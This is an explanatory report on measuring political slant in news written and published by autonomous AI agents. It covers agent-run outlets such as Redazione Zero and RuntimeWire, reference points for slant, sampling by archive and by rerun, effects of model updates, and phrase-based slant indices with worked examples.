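# Measuring editorial slant in AI agents that produce news autonomously

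## News written by AI agents, and what slant means

Political slant is a consistent tilt in news coverage toward one political side. Economists have measured it in newspapers and broadcasters for about two decades, often by comparing what outlets publish with what politicians say. More recently, a few publishers have handed editorial work to AI systems, which find, select, write and publish stories, in some cases before anyone has read them. Measures designed for human newsrooms may not work on what these systems publish.

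Aspen Digital describes AI agents as systems that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks without constant human direction. A writing assistant helps a journalist work faster but leaves the decisions to them. A news agent is an AI agent that does editorial work (finding, choosing, writing, checking or publishing stories) without a person approving each step. An agent-run outlet is a publication whose articles come mainly from news agents, however much human review remains.

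### How an agent-run outlet works

Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, leaves story choice and writing entirely to agents. Kahn (2026) interviewed its publisher, the software developer Emilio Salmeri, and describes the site's daily routine in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*. Each morning two agents, running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, gather news independently, and automated checks filter what they collect. The system then selects and writes stories, following an editorial charter published on the site. Separate AI verifiers check the facts in each article and block publication if they detect a problem. Finally, an AI editor writes an editorial explaining the day's choices.

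Salmeri sets the rules and safeguards but approves nothing before publication. The charter bans crime and court reporting, bans medical advice and dosage information, and requires that minors never be identifiable. He told Kahn that he put the strictest rules where his own responsibility is greatest. According to *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), readers can challenge a published article and get a response within 48 hours, and Salmeri alone makes the final decision on corrections and withdrawals. The site has published four corrections, one over a misinterpreted fact-check.

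Most of the other outlets in Kahn's feature involve a person in the process, but at different stages. At *Journal Métro* in Montreal, the editor-in-chief, Olivier Robichaud, is the only human on staff and verifies every draft before it appears. Tucson Daily Brief, in Arizona, automatically publishes routine summaries of other sites' feeds, but its founder, Nicholas De Leon, edits and fact-checks every draft about town hall meetings. He says those drafts are about 90% ready when he gets them. Moj Kraj, in Croatia, draws on more than 2,000 sources to cover over 124 localities. Its developer, Tihomir Jauk, scores the drafts on several factors, including neutrality, and only 20 to 30 of roughly 100 a day clear the threshold.

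RuntimeWire, an American site that the technologist Ryan Merket founded in May 2026, is harder to classify. Its best-known story began when Merket spotted a disclosure by OpenAI about rogue AI agents in the transcript of a talk at the Black Hat security conference. He judged it newsworthy himself and fed the transcript to his system, which cross-referenced the speakers, official materials and existing incident records. The first version was published about six minutes later, three hours before *Wired*'s. Merket puts his own byline on every story and says he is responsible for all of them, but he also describes his job as deciding what the system may publish automatically. Ingram, in *A replay of the “are bloggers journalists?” debate but with AI*, notes that RuntimeWire published 2.3% of the 71,796 stories written over one period, or about 1,650. Merket can hardly have read most of the roughly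 70,000 that were not published.

The number of such outlets depends on what one counts. Jindex.ai, a database of AI projects built by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya, lists about 30 worldwide. A single company, Daily News, has 45 local papers on its platform, which turns transcripts of public meetings and government documents into articles. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* reports that 34 of those papers have a human editor, who can make as many or as few decisions as they like. The other 11 are labeled as having no local editor yet.

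Journalists have only recently begun handing editorial decisions to AI agents. Space War (2025) reported that when the Italian daily *Il Foglio* printed an AI edition for a month in March 2025, its journalists still gave ChatGPT the subject and tone of each story. Any slant in the choice of subjects therefore came from the journalists. At Redazione Zero, no journalist chooses the subjects, which is the change that matters most for measuring slant.

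Nearly all of these descriptions come from the people who run the outlets, and Kahn's feature does not audit the accuracy of the outlets' articles, as Abu-Fadel points out. The operations are also small. One of them, a San Francisco site named The Dissent, had 5,787 visits in a month, according to the local news site Mission Local. The workflows are probably as their builders describe them, but the safeguards may not work as intended. Even if they do, safeguards against false statements would do little about slant.

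### What slant is

Slant is a consistent tilt of news content toward one political side, relative to a stated reference point. The tilt must be consistent because a single lopsided article may result from chance, such as which sources a reporter could reach or, for an agent, which web page failed to load. The reference point, which can be a body of text, a group of people or a set of ratings, sets the zero and the direction of the scale. Without one, the claim that an outlet leans left has no definite meaning, since the same article can be to the left of one newspaper and to the right of another.

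Slant is separate from factual error. An article can heavily favour one side even if every sentence in it is true, and an error such as the wrong date for a council meeting can favour nobody. Redazione Zero's verifiers look for errors, so its four corrections are some evidence about its accuracy but not about its slant.

Nor is slant the same as opinion. An editorial argues for a position openly, and readers know to take it that way. Slant concerns the news columns, where the outlet offers an account of what happened. A newspaper with fiercely partisan editorials may have quite even news pages, and the reverse is possible too. (Redazione Zero's daily editorial is an odd case, since its subject is the selection of the news.)

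Confusing slant with "bias" is more troublesome, because many people use that word for any departure from the truth. Suppose one party says that a bridge repair cost $40 million, the other says $60 million, and the accounts show $58 million. An article that reports $58 million is accurate and close to the second party's figure. On a scale whose zero lies midway between the parties, it counts as slanted toward the second party, while an article that wrongly reports $50 million scores zero. A slant score therefore doesn't measure an outlet's accuracy, but researchers can compute it without first settling who is right, which in politics they often cannot do.

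### Four ways in

In an invented town, Harlow Creek, the council votes 5 to 4 to raise the local minimum wage from $15 to $18 an hour. The same week, the owner of two diners announces that he will close one and blames the vote, and a state university publishes a study finding that employment stayed about the same after a similar rise in a neighbouring county. A news agent covering the town has these three items and sixty others in its feed, and has space for eight.

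An agent can introduce slant through story selection, before it has written anything. If it covers the diner and drops the study, or the reverse, it has tilted the week's news even if the article it runs is balanced. Readers are unlikely to notice, because the other article was never written.

Slant can also come from the choice of sources. For its story on the vote, the agent might quote the chamber of commerce and two restaurant owners, or a union organiser and two dishwashers, and quote them all accurately. Agents that work from the web may favour the chamber simply because it puts out a press release in clean text within the hour, which the dishwashers don't do.

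Framing is the choice of which aspects, causes and voices to stress in covering a given event. An article about the vote can stress how $18 an hour affects menu prices and small businesses, or how much $15 an hour leaves a worker after rent. The Hermes Center's *La rappresentazione mediatica dell'IA* (2026), an Italian study of how newspapers cover AI, uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of a frame as an interpretive border that guides how people recognise, order and give meaning to facts without changing them.

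The last source of slant is wording. "Wage mandate" and "living wage" can refer to the same three-dollar wage increase, but each phrase is more common in one party's speeches than in the other's.

The story about the diner can appeal more to one side without naming a party or endorsing anyone's policy. The Media Bias Detector, a University of Pennsylvania project that uses language models to label news articles, likewise defines political lean so that an article can have one without mentioning either party or advocating its policies.

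The four overlap. Whom an article quotes largely determines its frame, and loaded phrases often appear in quotations. The Pennsylvania project's paper, *The Media Bias Detector* (2025), uses only two categories, the topics that outlets cover or ignore and the way they frame the issues they cover. Dividing slant four ways is useful because each of the usual measures detects only part of the problem. A count of partisan phrases, for example, would not show that an outlet had left a study unreported.

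All four can enter Redazione Zero's workflow. Its two gathering agents run on models from different companies, which gives some protection against the quirks of one model. But if both models prefer certain kinds of story, the second agent will confirm the first's choices. The charter bans crime and court reporting, understandably, because a mistake in such a story can ruin someone. The ban also removes a subject on which parties compete, so the site's mix of topics will differ from an ordinary newspaper's for reasons that may have nothing to do with politics. Anyone who measures the site's story selection has to decide how to handle that difference.

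### Where a tilt can come from

Developers train the language models inside these systems in two stages. The first produces a base model, which learns from an enormous collection of writing to predict how a passage is likely to continue. The second, called post-training, uses example answers, ratings of the model's outputs and written rules to make it behave like an assistant. Either stage could introduce a political tilt. The training text may contain more of one side's vocabulary, and the people or models rating the outputs may favor answers that lean one way.

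The outlet's own instructions can also add slant. Each reporter agent at The Dissent has a name, a beat and a written persona. The metro agent, for instance, is described in its biography as noticing who has lived on a block for thirty years and who has just moved in. If the model follows it, this description is a standing instruction to frame city news around old residents and newcomers, which in San Francisco is close to a political position on housing.

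Slant may also come from an agent's source material. The Dissent's agents search news articles and forums such as Reddit, and Mission Local found that The Dissent's reporting depended heavily on other people's work. One story, about a former immigration informant, closely resembled a Mission Local investigation from 56 days earlier. When an agent rewrites a slanted article, some of the slant may remain, and a score for the finished text will then mix the original's slant with whatever the agent added.

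Economists classify the causes of slant by whether the slant would persist if the audience changed. Supply-side bias would persist, because it comes from the people or tools that make the news. Ownership is the classic human case. Iván Zsolt Nagy used to edit Hungary's most widely read independent daily, which was then bought by a government-friendly media network, as he recounted in Columbia Journalism Review in November 2025. If a newspaper's coverage shifts toward the government after such a sale while its readers stay the same, the cause is on the supply side. In a survey reported by the Reuters Institute, 72% of Croatian respondents thought that media owners influenced news coverage, although their beliefs do not show how often owners do so.

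Demand-driven bias arises when a producer adjusts to what its audience wants to read. The human editors at Daily News have an incentive to do this because they pay the company at least $299 a month and earn the money back from subscriptions. An editor in a town that votes heavily for one party might see cancellations after every story that embarrasses the local congressman and gradually run fewer such stories. This could happen whatever the editor's own politics. There is no evidence that any Daily News editor has done this. One of them, Omar Billawala, who runs the papers for San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland, worried instead about the supply side, telling Columbia Journalism Review, "Your own bias creeps in."

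If a news agent's slant comes from training, it is like the Hungarian owner's, since it would persist even if every reader were replaced. If it appears because someone has set the agent to maximise clicks or subscriptions, it is like the nervous editor's. The resulting articles could be word for word the same, so even a good slant score would not distinguish the two causes. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a publisher can change models within a day but can't replace its readers that quickly.

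### Can the old measures be trusted?

The established measures of slant are based on assumptions about how human journalists behave. One assumption is that a newspaper that selects stories to favour one party will also tend to use that party's phrases. Post-training may well break that link. If a developer trains a model to avoid loaded language, its articles will be neutrally worded whichever stories it selects. A measure based on wording would then score the outlet near zero even if its story selection were slanted, whereas a human-run paper with the same score might really have little slant.

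Researchers need equal scores to mean equal slant, whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Statisticians call this property measurement invariance, and applying an existing formula to machine-written text does not guarantee it.

One advantage of studying agent-run outlets is that some keep and publish records that newspapers rarely do. The Dissent lists the language models its agents use and the sites they scrape. It also lets visitors follow a story run by run, including runs in which an agent decided nothing was worth a story. Merket says he publishes RuntimeWire's operating statistics.

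Some outlets have begun measuring their own slant. Moj Kraj screens its drafts partly for neutrality, and Daily News uses AI to give each article an internal score after publication, based partly on its political leaning. If an outlet discards articles that a language model rates as slanted, and a researcher then rates the remaining articles with a similar model, the outlet will almost certainly look neutral. Neither model will detect a slant that both share.

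## Choosing a reference point and a sample of articles

Slant is relative to a reference point, so one article can have several correct scores. Suppose a rater scores the Harlow Creek agent's story about the wage vote at −0.5, on a scale where negative numbers are to the left and zero is the midpoint between the two parties. The same rater scores the county's daily newspaper at −0.8. The agent's story is then 0.5 to the left of the parties' midpoint and 0.3 to the right of the newspaper.

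Moving the scale's zero point shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the gaps between outlets unchanged. "The agent is to the right of the county paper" is therefore a safer claim than "the agent leans left". Changing which political divide the scale measures is a bigger problem, because it can reorder the outlets. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 7,434 Americans about 20 contested issues. The main axis in their answers was liberal-conservative, but views on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to it. A local outlet that writes mostly about a union dispute could therefore have a strong slant that barely shows on a liberal-conservative scale.

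### What to compare articles with

Economists have often used legislators' language as the reference point. Legislators' party labels are public, they speak at length on the record, and researchers don't have to judge for themselves which phrases are left-wing. A score built on their speeches can show which party an outlet sounds like, and researchers can compare it with two decades of results for human newspapers. But it can't show that the outlet is fair, because the midpoint moves whenever a party changes its vocabulary, and the scale doesn't cover questions on which both parties agree. The method also suits two-party legislatures best. Redazione Zero and Moj Kraj publish in countries with many parties, where a researcher must first decide which ones define the ends of the scale.

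The average voter is an attractive alternative, since voters are the ones who have to trust the news. The essay *AI's Political Architecture* assumes that contested issues have no ground truth, so researchers can only compare outputs with one another. Its author, with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, showed chatbots' answers on political topics to a representative sample of Americans and averaged their ratings. Respondents saw a noticeable left-wing slant in every major model except Gemini. Republicans saw more of it than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five models.

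Ratings like these can support a claim about how the public perceives an outlet, but they don't establish that the outlet is neutral. Stray and colleagues point out that nobody has argued that the distribution of public opinion is neutral. The average also moves with the electorate, so an article's rating could change from balanced to slanted even if its text stayed the same. The ratings also can't cover stories that an outlet never ran.

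Comparing the agent with human outlets that covered the same events shows how coverage changes when an agent replaces journalists, which is probably what most people want to know about agent-run news. But human outlets have slants too, so an agent compared with three left-leaning papers would get a slant score of zero if it matched them exactly. The agent may also have rewritten those papers' articles, and would then resemble them for that reason alone.

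Expert standards replace the comparison text with written rules. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) used interviews with senior experts to write editorial standards for AI responses. A flowchart leads to a yes-or-no verdict of "approximate neutrality", and only responses that fail are labelled left or right. Such a standard can support the claim that a text breaks a stated rule, and anyone can check the reasoning. However, it doesn't rank the texts that pass, and another panel might write different rules. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) gives several definitions of political bias that a rule could use, including favouring a side through evaluative words and repeatedly highlighting one side's scandals, and an outlet could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

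Raters may also make little use of the standard they are given. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had language models judge encyclopedia articles against an eight-part definition of neutrality, then judge 100 pairs of articles again without it. The labels were identical 86.25% of the time. Either the models' default standard already matched the definition, or the definition had little effect. In both cases, the reference point in practice was mostly the models' default standard.

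The outlet's own charter is the narrowest reference point. It lets a researcher show that Redazione Zero broke a promise to its readers, which would be a serious finding. But it doesn't allow comparisons between outlets, because each writes its own charter, and an openly partisan outlet could follow its charter perfectly.

Human coverage of the same events is probably the best main reference point for most questions about agent-run outlets, with legislators' language as a second. If the agent is left of the human papers and right of the midpoint between the parties, the papers must lean right, and a reader should know that before drawing conclusions about the agent.

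### Is any reference point neutral?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality, meaning not favouring some political viewpoints over others, is out of reach. The ideal of neutrality endorses particular values, such as tolerance and civility. The political centre is also a position, held by moderates, and doing nothing favours whichever side is stronger. No one can confirm that an attempt at neutrality succeeded, because its consequences are uncertain and the intent behind it is hidden. On the technical side, they add that the people who produce and curate training data have views, and that a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer because language models choose words partly by chance.

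They conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, borrowing the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They propose eight techniques for doing so. When answering a single question, a model can refuse, give a related reply that avoids the question, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label its own bias. A whole system can treat all users and topics alike, mirror each user's views, or disclose its leanings. Many systems with different biases can also coexist, so that people can choose among them.

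Several of these have counterparts in agent-run news. Redazione Zero's ban on crime reporting works like a refusal, and an agent that quotes both the chamber of commerce and the dishwashers is attempting pluralism. Fisher and colleagues' reflective neutrality, which means mirroring each user's views, is close to what economists call demand-driven bias. A publisher could therefore approximate reflective neutrality while slanting every article to match its readers' views.

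The argument about inaction is the strongest one for news, because an agent that decides not to cover the university's employment study helps one side without writing anything. The technical arguments are weaker. Biased training data makes a neutral model hard to build, but not necessarily impossible, and occasional one-sided articles aren't slant unless they consistently favor the same side. The claim about the middle is right, but it poses little problem for a researcher because a scale needs only an agreed zero point.

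If no neutral point exists, it is unclear what the proposal's approximations are approximating. One way to avoid this problem is to treat neutrality as consistency instead of trying to locate the middle. A researcher can swap the parties in a set of invented facts and see whether the agent's treatment of them changes. Fisher and colleagues' related technique of treating topics alike would have a model express similar sentiment about Trump and Obama. Invented facts make for a cleaner test because two real politicians may have earned different treatment.

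Stray and colleagues instead define the neutral answer to a contested question as the one with the highest equal approval from both sides. On each of their 20 issues, at least one AI answer had an approval score above 0.60 from both sides, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers that gave each side a paragraph averaged 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. Opponents can evidently agree on which answers are acceptable, so the zero point need not be arbitrary. This definition of neutrality still rests on values, since Stray and colleagues justify equal approval by the value of a source that both sides trust. They tested chatbots' answers to policy questions, so the result may not carry over to news reports.

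Fisher and colleagues' own test of AI models is less useful. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about 21%. But GPT-4o also labelled the responses, and a human check of 15 outputs from each set of questions found only 75% agreement with its labels.

### Scoring articles or outlets

Researchers must also decide whether a score describes an article, an agent or an outlet. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, a working paper from Tel Aviv University's Foerder Institute, show how much articles can differ from their outlet's average. Two experts rated articles from −3 (very left-wing) to 3 (very right-wing), considering their language, political position and choice of issues. The researchers trained a language model on 3,033 of these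 articles and applied it to about a million that some 100 US outlets published online in 2019. On 726 held-out articles, the model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.76. A score of zero means that raters found an article moderate, and the researchers explicitly decline to call such articles unbiased.

Differences between outlets accounted for only 30% of the variance in slant, and differences among articles within the same outlet accounted for the rest. Braghieri and colleagues calculated these shares from the experts' ratings after subtracting the variance due to disagreement between raters, which would otherwise have inflated the within-outlet share. The averages for the New York Times and Fox News were 0.88 points apart, yet at least half of each outlet's articles were neutral or leaned against its usual side, so giving every Fox article the Fox average would misplace many of them.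 The error also affects research on readers. The gap in slant between what Republicans and Democrats read on Facebook was 53% larger when the researchers scored each article individually than when they used its outlet's average.

Some of the variation within outlets comes from mixing opinion with news. Opinion pieces made up 22% of the articles, and 43% of opinion pieces scored 2 or more in either direction, compared with 2% of other articles. Studies of news articles should exclude opinion pieces, which will probably narrow the spread of scores.

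These figures describe human newsrooms, and agent-run outlets could differ in either direction. One model may write more uniformly than fifty reporters, or The Dissent's personas may make its agents differ as much as columnists do. The safest course is to score every article, note which agent wrote it, and average the scores afterwards. Daily News's local papers are separate outlets to their readers, but they share a platform, so treating each as an independent case would overstate the evidence.

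### The archive and the rerun

The simplest sample of an agent's work is its published archive. The archive contains what readers could see after every filter and human edit, so it is the right sample for a claim about an outlet's coverage. Drawing days at random and taking every article from each guards against picking convenient weeks. But the archive holds only one outcome per day, so it can't show whether the agent would choose the diner story again from the same feed. It also omits whatever the filters removed. RuntimeWire's system writes far more stories than the site publishes, so its archive is a poor guide to what its writing agents tend to produce.

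In a rerun, the researcher gives the same system the same inputs. For Harlow Creek, that means saving the 63 items in the feed, running the agent on them 20 times, and counting how often it picks the diner and how often it picks the study. If it picks the diner 19 times and the study twice, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The researcher can also change one component at a time, such as the model or the persona. However, reruns require the outlet's code and prompts, and they show what the system would publish, which may differ from what it did publish.

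A single rerun is not enough, because agents vary between identical runs. Developers can reduce the role of chance in a model's choice of words by lowering a setting called temperature. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports on 60,000 attempts at tasks by AI agents, in which the variation persisted at temperature zero and sometimes grew. Smaller effects take more runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of coding agents in which detecting a 2-point gain in success rate took about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Likewise, detecting a slant half as large takes roughly four times as many runs.

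Web searches also add variation. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on a research agent, reports sending 100 queries to Google twice. On average, 7.67 of the top ten results were the same when a query was repeated almost immediately, and 6.01 were the same after about a week. An agent that searches again on Friday will therefore read some different pages from the ones it read on Monday. Giving it Monday's saved pages isolates the effect of the model and its instructions, while a new search tests the whole system, including the search engine.

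### When the provider changes the model

For every run, a researcher should save the prompts, the settings, the date, the retrieved pages and the exact name of the model. Many model names are aliases, which a provider can point at a new model at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the name deepseek-chat had covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. It is better to use a snapshot, a name that refers to one fixed version. All nine providers examined in the paper offer dated or versioned names, but none lets an outsider verify which model is answering. Providers can also change safety filters, hidden instructions or the routing of requests without changing the name.

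Even a snapshot's behaviour may change over time. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. GPT-4.1 received identical prompts under the same dated model name in September 2025 and September 2026, with 5,400 calls each time. The overall pattern of bias changed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005). There is no record of which model served the 2025 responses, so their attribution to GPT-4.1 relies on the code that made the calls.

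Replacing a model can also change where a bias appears. DeepSeek's 2025 model gave founders from elite universities much larger sums than other founders it funded. That gap shrank with its 2026 successor, but the gap in how often the two groups got any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. A news agent might similarly drop its loaded phrases after an update but start favouring one side's stories, and a researcher who tracked only wording would report an improvement.

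Articles from before and after an update therefore belong in separate samples. Ideally the researcher also runs both versions on the same saved feeds while the old one is still available. That may not be long, since only one of Facchini's four original models was still available under its old name and access route a year later. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) raises the question of whether changes in models' behaviour come from updates, new guardrails or outside events. When both versions receive the same saved feed, differences in the news can't explain differences in their output.

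### Matching articles by event

Outlets cover different events, and some events produce more one-sided articles whoever writes them. The matched-event design removes this difference by comparing human and agent articles about the same event. The researcher lists events, finds the articles about each from both kinds of outlet, scores them, subtracts the human score from the agent score within each event, and averages the differences. In a regression, the equivalent is

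score = event effect + *b* × (1 if an agent wrote the article, 0 if a person did) + error,

where *b* is the agent's average difference from human coverage. *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) uses event effects of this kind to study outlets' tone. For *You're Not Gonna Believe This* (2025), researchers paired CNN and Fox News articles by a similarity score and checked 100 high-scoring pairs by hand. All of them matched.

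Choosing to compare overall averages or matched stories can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose the county paper's stories about business closures average +1 and its stories about workers' pay average −1, and it runs five of each, so its overall average is 0. The agent writes every story 0.3 points further left than the paper would, but it runs eight closures and two pay stories. Its average is (8 × 0.7 + 2 × −1.3) / 10 = +0.3. A comparison of averages puts the agent 0.3 to the right of the paper, while a matched comparison puts it 0.3 to the left. Both results are correct, because the agent's choice of stories moved its coverage 0.6 to the right and its treatment of them moved it 0.3 back to the left.

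A matched sample leaves out events that only one outlet covered, so it can't reveal slant in story selection. It also favours big events, which everyone covers, over the council meetings that make up much of local news. Timing can also mislead. An agent can publish within minutes, as RuntimeWire did with its Black Hat story, and an article written that fast may quote fewer people because nobody else has commented yet. It helps to compare articles from the same stage of a story and to exclude agent articles that rewrite the human article in the pair.

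### How many articles are enough

An agent that publishes 20 articles a day produces 600 in a month, but they contain less information than 600 unrelated articles would. Articles from one day share the same news and often the same retrieved pages, so their scores tend to move together. Statisticians measure this with the within-day correlation, ρ, which is 0 if articles from the same day are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all have the same score. With *m* articles a day, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

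design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The month's 600 articles then provide about as much information as 600 / 2.9 ≈ 207 independent ones.

The loss matters when the tilt is small. In Braghieri and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of slant was 0.95 across all articles, which implies roughly 0.8 within a typical outlet. If the agent's articles vary that much, treating all 600 as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.06 points, while the correct margin is about 0.11. An average slant of 0.08 would then be mistaken for a finding when it could be due to chance.

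Facchini's results show the same effect in real data. Between 2025 and 2026, GPT-4.1's preference for founders from elite universities fell by about a fifth. The fall was statistically significant when the analysis treated each call as independent (p = 0.029 after correction for multiple tests), but not when it accounted for the calls using only 36 founder names (p = 0.585).

Adding days helps much more than adding articles per day. Doubling the output to 40 articles a day over the same 30 days raises the total to 1,200 but the effective number only to about 245. Keeping to 20 a day for 60 days also gives 1,200 articles, but the effective number is about 414. If ρ is 0.1, the effective number for 30 days can't exceed 300, however many articles the agent publishes. The value 0.1 is only an assumption, and a researcher should estimate ρ from a pilot sample, since at 0.2 the effective number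 for the original 600 articles would be just 125. Running the agent 20 times on Tuesday's feed doesn't get around the limit either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the agent handles Tuesday's news.

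## Comparing an agent's wording with that of politicians

Conservative opponents of the US federal tax on inherited wealth coined the name "death tax" for it. In Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. To find out whether newspapers' slant follows their readers' politics, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, used such differences to build a phrase index, which scores an outlet by how closely its wording resembles that of each party's politicians. Other researchers have since adapted the index to television, Reddit comments and the output of language models.

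### Building the index

Gentzkow and Shapiro began with the 2005 Congressional Record, the transcript of speeches in Congress. They removed very common words and reduced the rest to their stems, so that "war on terror" and "war against terror" counted as one phrase. Then they counted how often each party's members used each two-word and three-word phrase. Many of these phrases were useless for scoring newspapers because they were parliamentary procedure ("yield the remainder of my time") or used by everyone ("third quarter"). To remove these, they kept only two-word phrases that appeared in 200 to 15,000 newspaper headlines and three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 1,000.

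They ranked the remaining phrases by a chi-squared statistic:

χ² = (R × D′ − D × R′)² / [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)]

Here R and D are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and R′ and D′ are the numbers of times they used all other phrases of the same length. A high value means the parties' rates differ by more than chance would easily produce. Dividing Republican uses by Democratic uses would fill the top of the list with phrases that one Republican said once and no Democrat said. The final list of 1,000 contained the 500 highest-ranked phrases of each length. "Personal accounts" came out as strongly Republican and "private accounts" as strongly Democratic. Both were names for Bush's proposed Social Security accounts, and a Republican consultant had recommended the first.

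The next step connects each phrase to ideology. Gentzkow and Shapiro measured a legislator's ideology, *y*, as George W. Bush's share of the two-party vote in that legislator's district or state in 2004. They also calculated *f*, the share that each phrase made up of the legislator's total uses of the 1,000 phrases. For each phrase they then fitted a straight line across all legislators:

*f* = *a* + *b* × *y*

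The intercept *a* is the phrase's expected share for a legislator whose constituents gave Bush no votes. The slope *b* is how much that share changes as Bush's vote rises from 0 to 100%, so it is positive for "death tax" and negative for "estate tax".

To score an outlet, a researcher calculates the same shares from its articles and finds the value of *y* that fits them best:

score = sum of *b*(*f* − *a*) / sum of *b*²

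Both sums run over all the phrases. If the outlet used every phrase exactly as often as the lines predict for some value of *y*, then *f* − *a* would equal *b* × *y* for every phrase, and the formula would return that *y*. A phrase whose use is unrelated to ideology has a slope near zero and barely affects the result.

Gentzkow and Shapiro scored 433 American daily newspapers, which had 74% of the country's daily circulation. They left out Associated Press stories and, as far as the databases allowed, opinion pieces. The average score was about 0.47, meaning the average paper's wording was like that of a legislator from a place where Bush won about 47% of the vote.

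They tested the index on the legislators themselves, and its scores correlated with ideology at 0.61. Squaring that gives 37%, so if newspapers' scores are equally noisy, about 63% of the variation among them is noise. They also compared newspapers' scores with ratings by users of the website Mondo Times. Among papers that used the phrases at least 25,000 times in the year, the correlation was 0.40. Those users were rating opinion pages too, and most papers had only a few ratings, so a very high correlation was unlikely.

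Noise on this scale does limited harm in a study of hundreds of newspapers, where much of it averages out, but it is a bigger problem when judging a single agent-run outlet.

### A worked example

Suppose an index contains only "estate tax" and "death tax", with the invented coefficients below. In one month, an agent uses "estate tax" 12 times and "death tax" 4 times, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25.

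| Phrase | *a* | *b* | *f* | *f* − *a* | *b*(*f* − *a*) | *b*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| estate tax | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| death tax | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Sum | | | | | 0.06 | 0.72 |

The score is 0.06 / 0.72, or about 0.08. The midpoint of the scale is 0.5, so the agent apparently writes like a legislator from one of the most Democratic districts in the country.

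However, this score is based on only 16 uses. With two phrases, the formula simplifies to (0.8 − the share of "estate tax") / 0.6. If the uses are independent, the standard error of the share is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 16), or about 0.11, and dividing by 0.6 gives a standard error of about 0.18 for the score. The 95% confidence interval is −0.27 to 0.44. The agent may well prefer the Democrats' term, although an agent choosing between the terms at random with equal probability would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The sample is too small to show how strong any preference is. The standard deviation among Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspapers was only about 0.04, and reducing the agent's standard error to that level would take about 325 independent uses.

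The 16 uses are probably not independent either. If they came from four articles that each used one of the terms four times, the agent made only four choices, and the standard error doubles to 0.36. Gentzkow and Shapiro reduced this problem by counting the articles that contained a phrase instead of every use of it.

Even with plenty of data, the score's level would be hard to interpret. In 2005 the *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the ratio in the more conservative *Washington Times* was 1.3. With the invented coefficients, the *Post* would score −0.22 and the *Times* 0.39. These scores rank the papers correctly, but both fall on the Democratic side of 0.5 because "estate tax" is also the tax's ordinary legal name. An agent instructed to use official names would score as a Democrat on this subject. Gentzkow and Shapiro present their index as a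 way to compare newspapers with one another, not with unbiased reporting.

### Applying the idea to language models

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a Manhattan Institute report, compared the wording of 28 language models with that of Congress. Rozado used a chi-squared statistic to choose 1,000 two-word terms for each party from congressional speeches from 2010 to 2022. To exclude congressional jargon, he kept only terms among the 200,000 most common in a sample of *New York Times* articles.

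Instead of fitting a line for each phrase, Rozado measured how far each model's use of the terms was from each party's. His measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares two sets of shares, P and Q, with their average, M:

JSD = ½ × sum of P × log(P / M) + ½ × sum of Q × log(Q / M)

If P and Q are identical, they both equal M, so every logarithm is zero and the divergence is zero. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence reaches its maximum of 1 when the two sets have no terms in common. Rozado's score is a model's divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means the model's wording is closer to the Democrats'.

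In the two-phrase example, suppose Democrats use "estate tax" 80% of the time and Republicans use it 20% of the time. An agent that uses it 75% of the time has a divergence of about 0.003 from the Democrats and 0.232 from the Republicans, and its score is the difference, −0.23. The sign shows which party's wording the agent's is closer to, but the size has no natural unit, whereas Gentzkow and Shapiro's score corresponds to a type of district.

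To validate the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles that 48 human-run outlets published between 2017 and 2023, treating each outlet's output in a year as one unit. The scores correlated at 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' political bias by the organisation AllSides. That is twice the correlation Gentzkow and Shapiro found with Mondo Times, but the two tests used different outlets and raters. Rozado's units also averaged at least about 3,000 articles, which many agent-run outlets would take a long time to produce.

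He then tested 20 conversational models with post-training and six base models without it. All 20 conversational models were closer to the Democrats in wording. The base models leaned the same way, but much less. This suggests that post-training adds to the tilt, though Rozado points out that base models often write incoherently, which could hide a tilt they already have.

The study also included two models that developers had deliberately slanted by training them further on partisan text. As expected, LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic terms than Republican ones. RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican terms, even though its results on Rozado's other three tests (policy positions, sentiment towards politicians and answers to political quizzes) matched its intended politics. He suggests that LeftwingGPT may be more slanted, or that Democrats' terms, such as "health insurance" and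 "domestic violence", may be more common in everyday English than Republicans' terms, such as "balanced budget".

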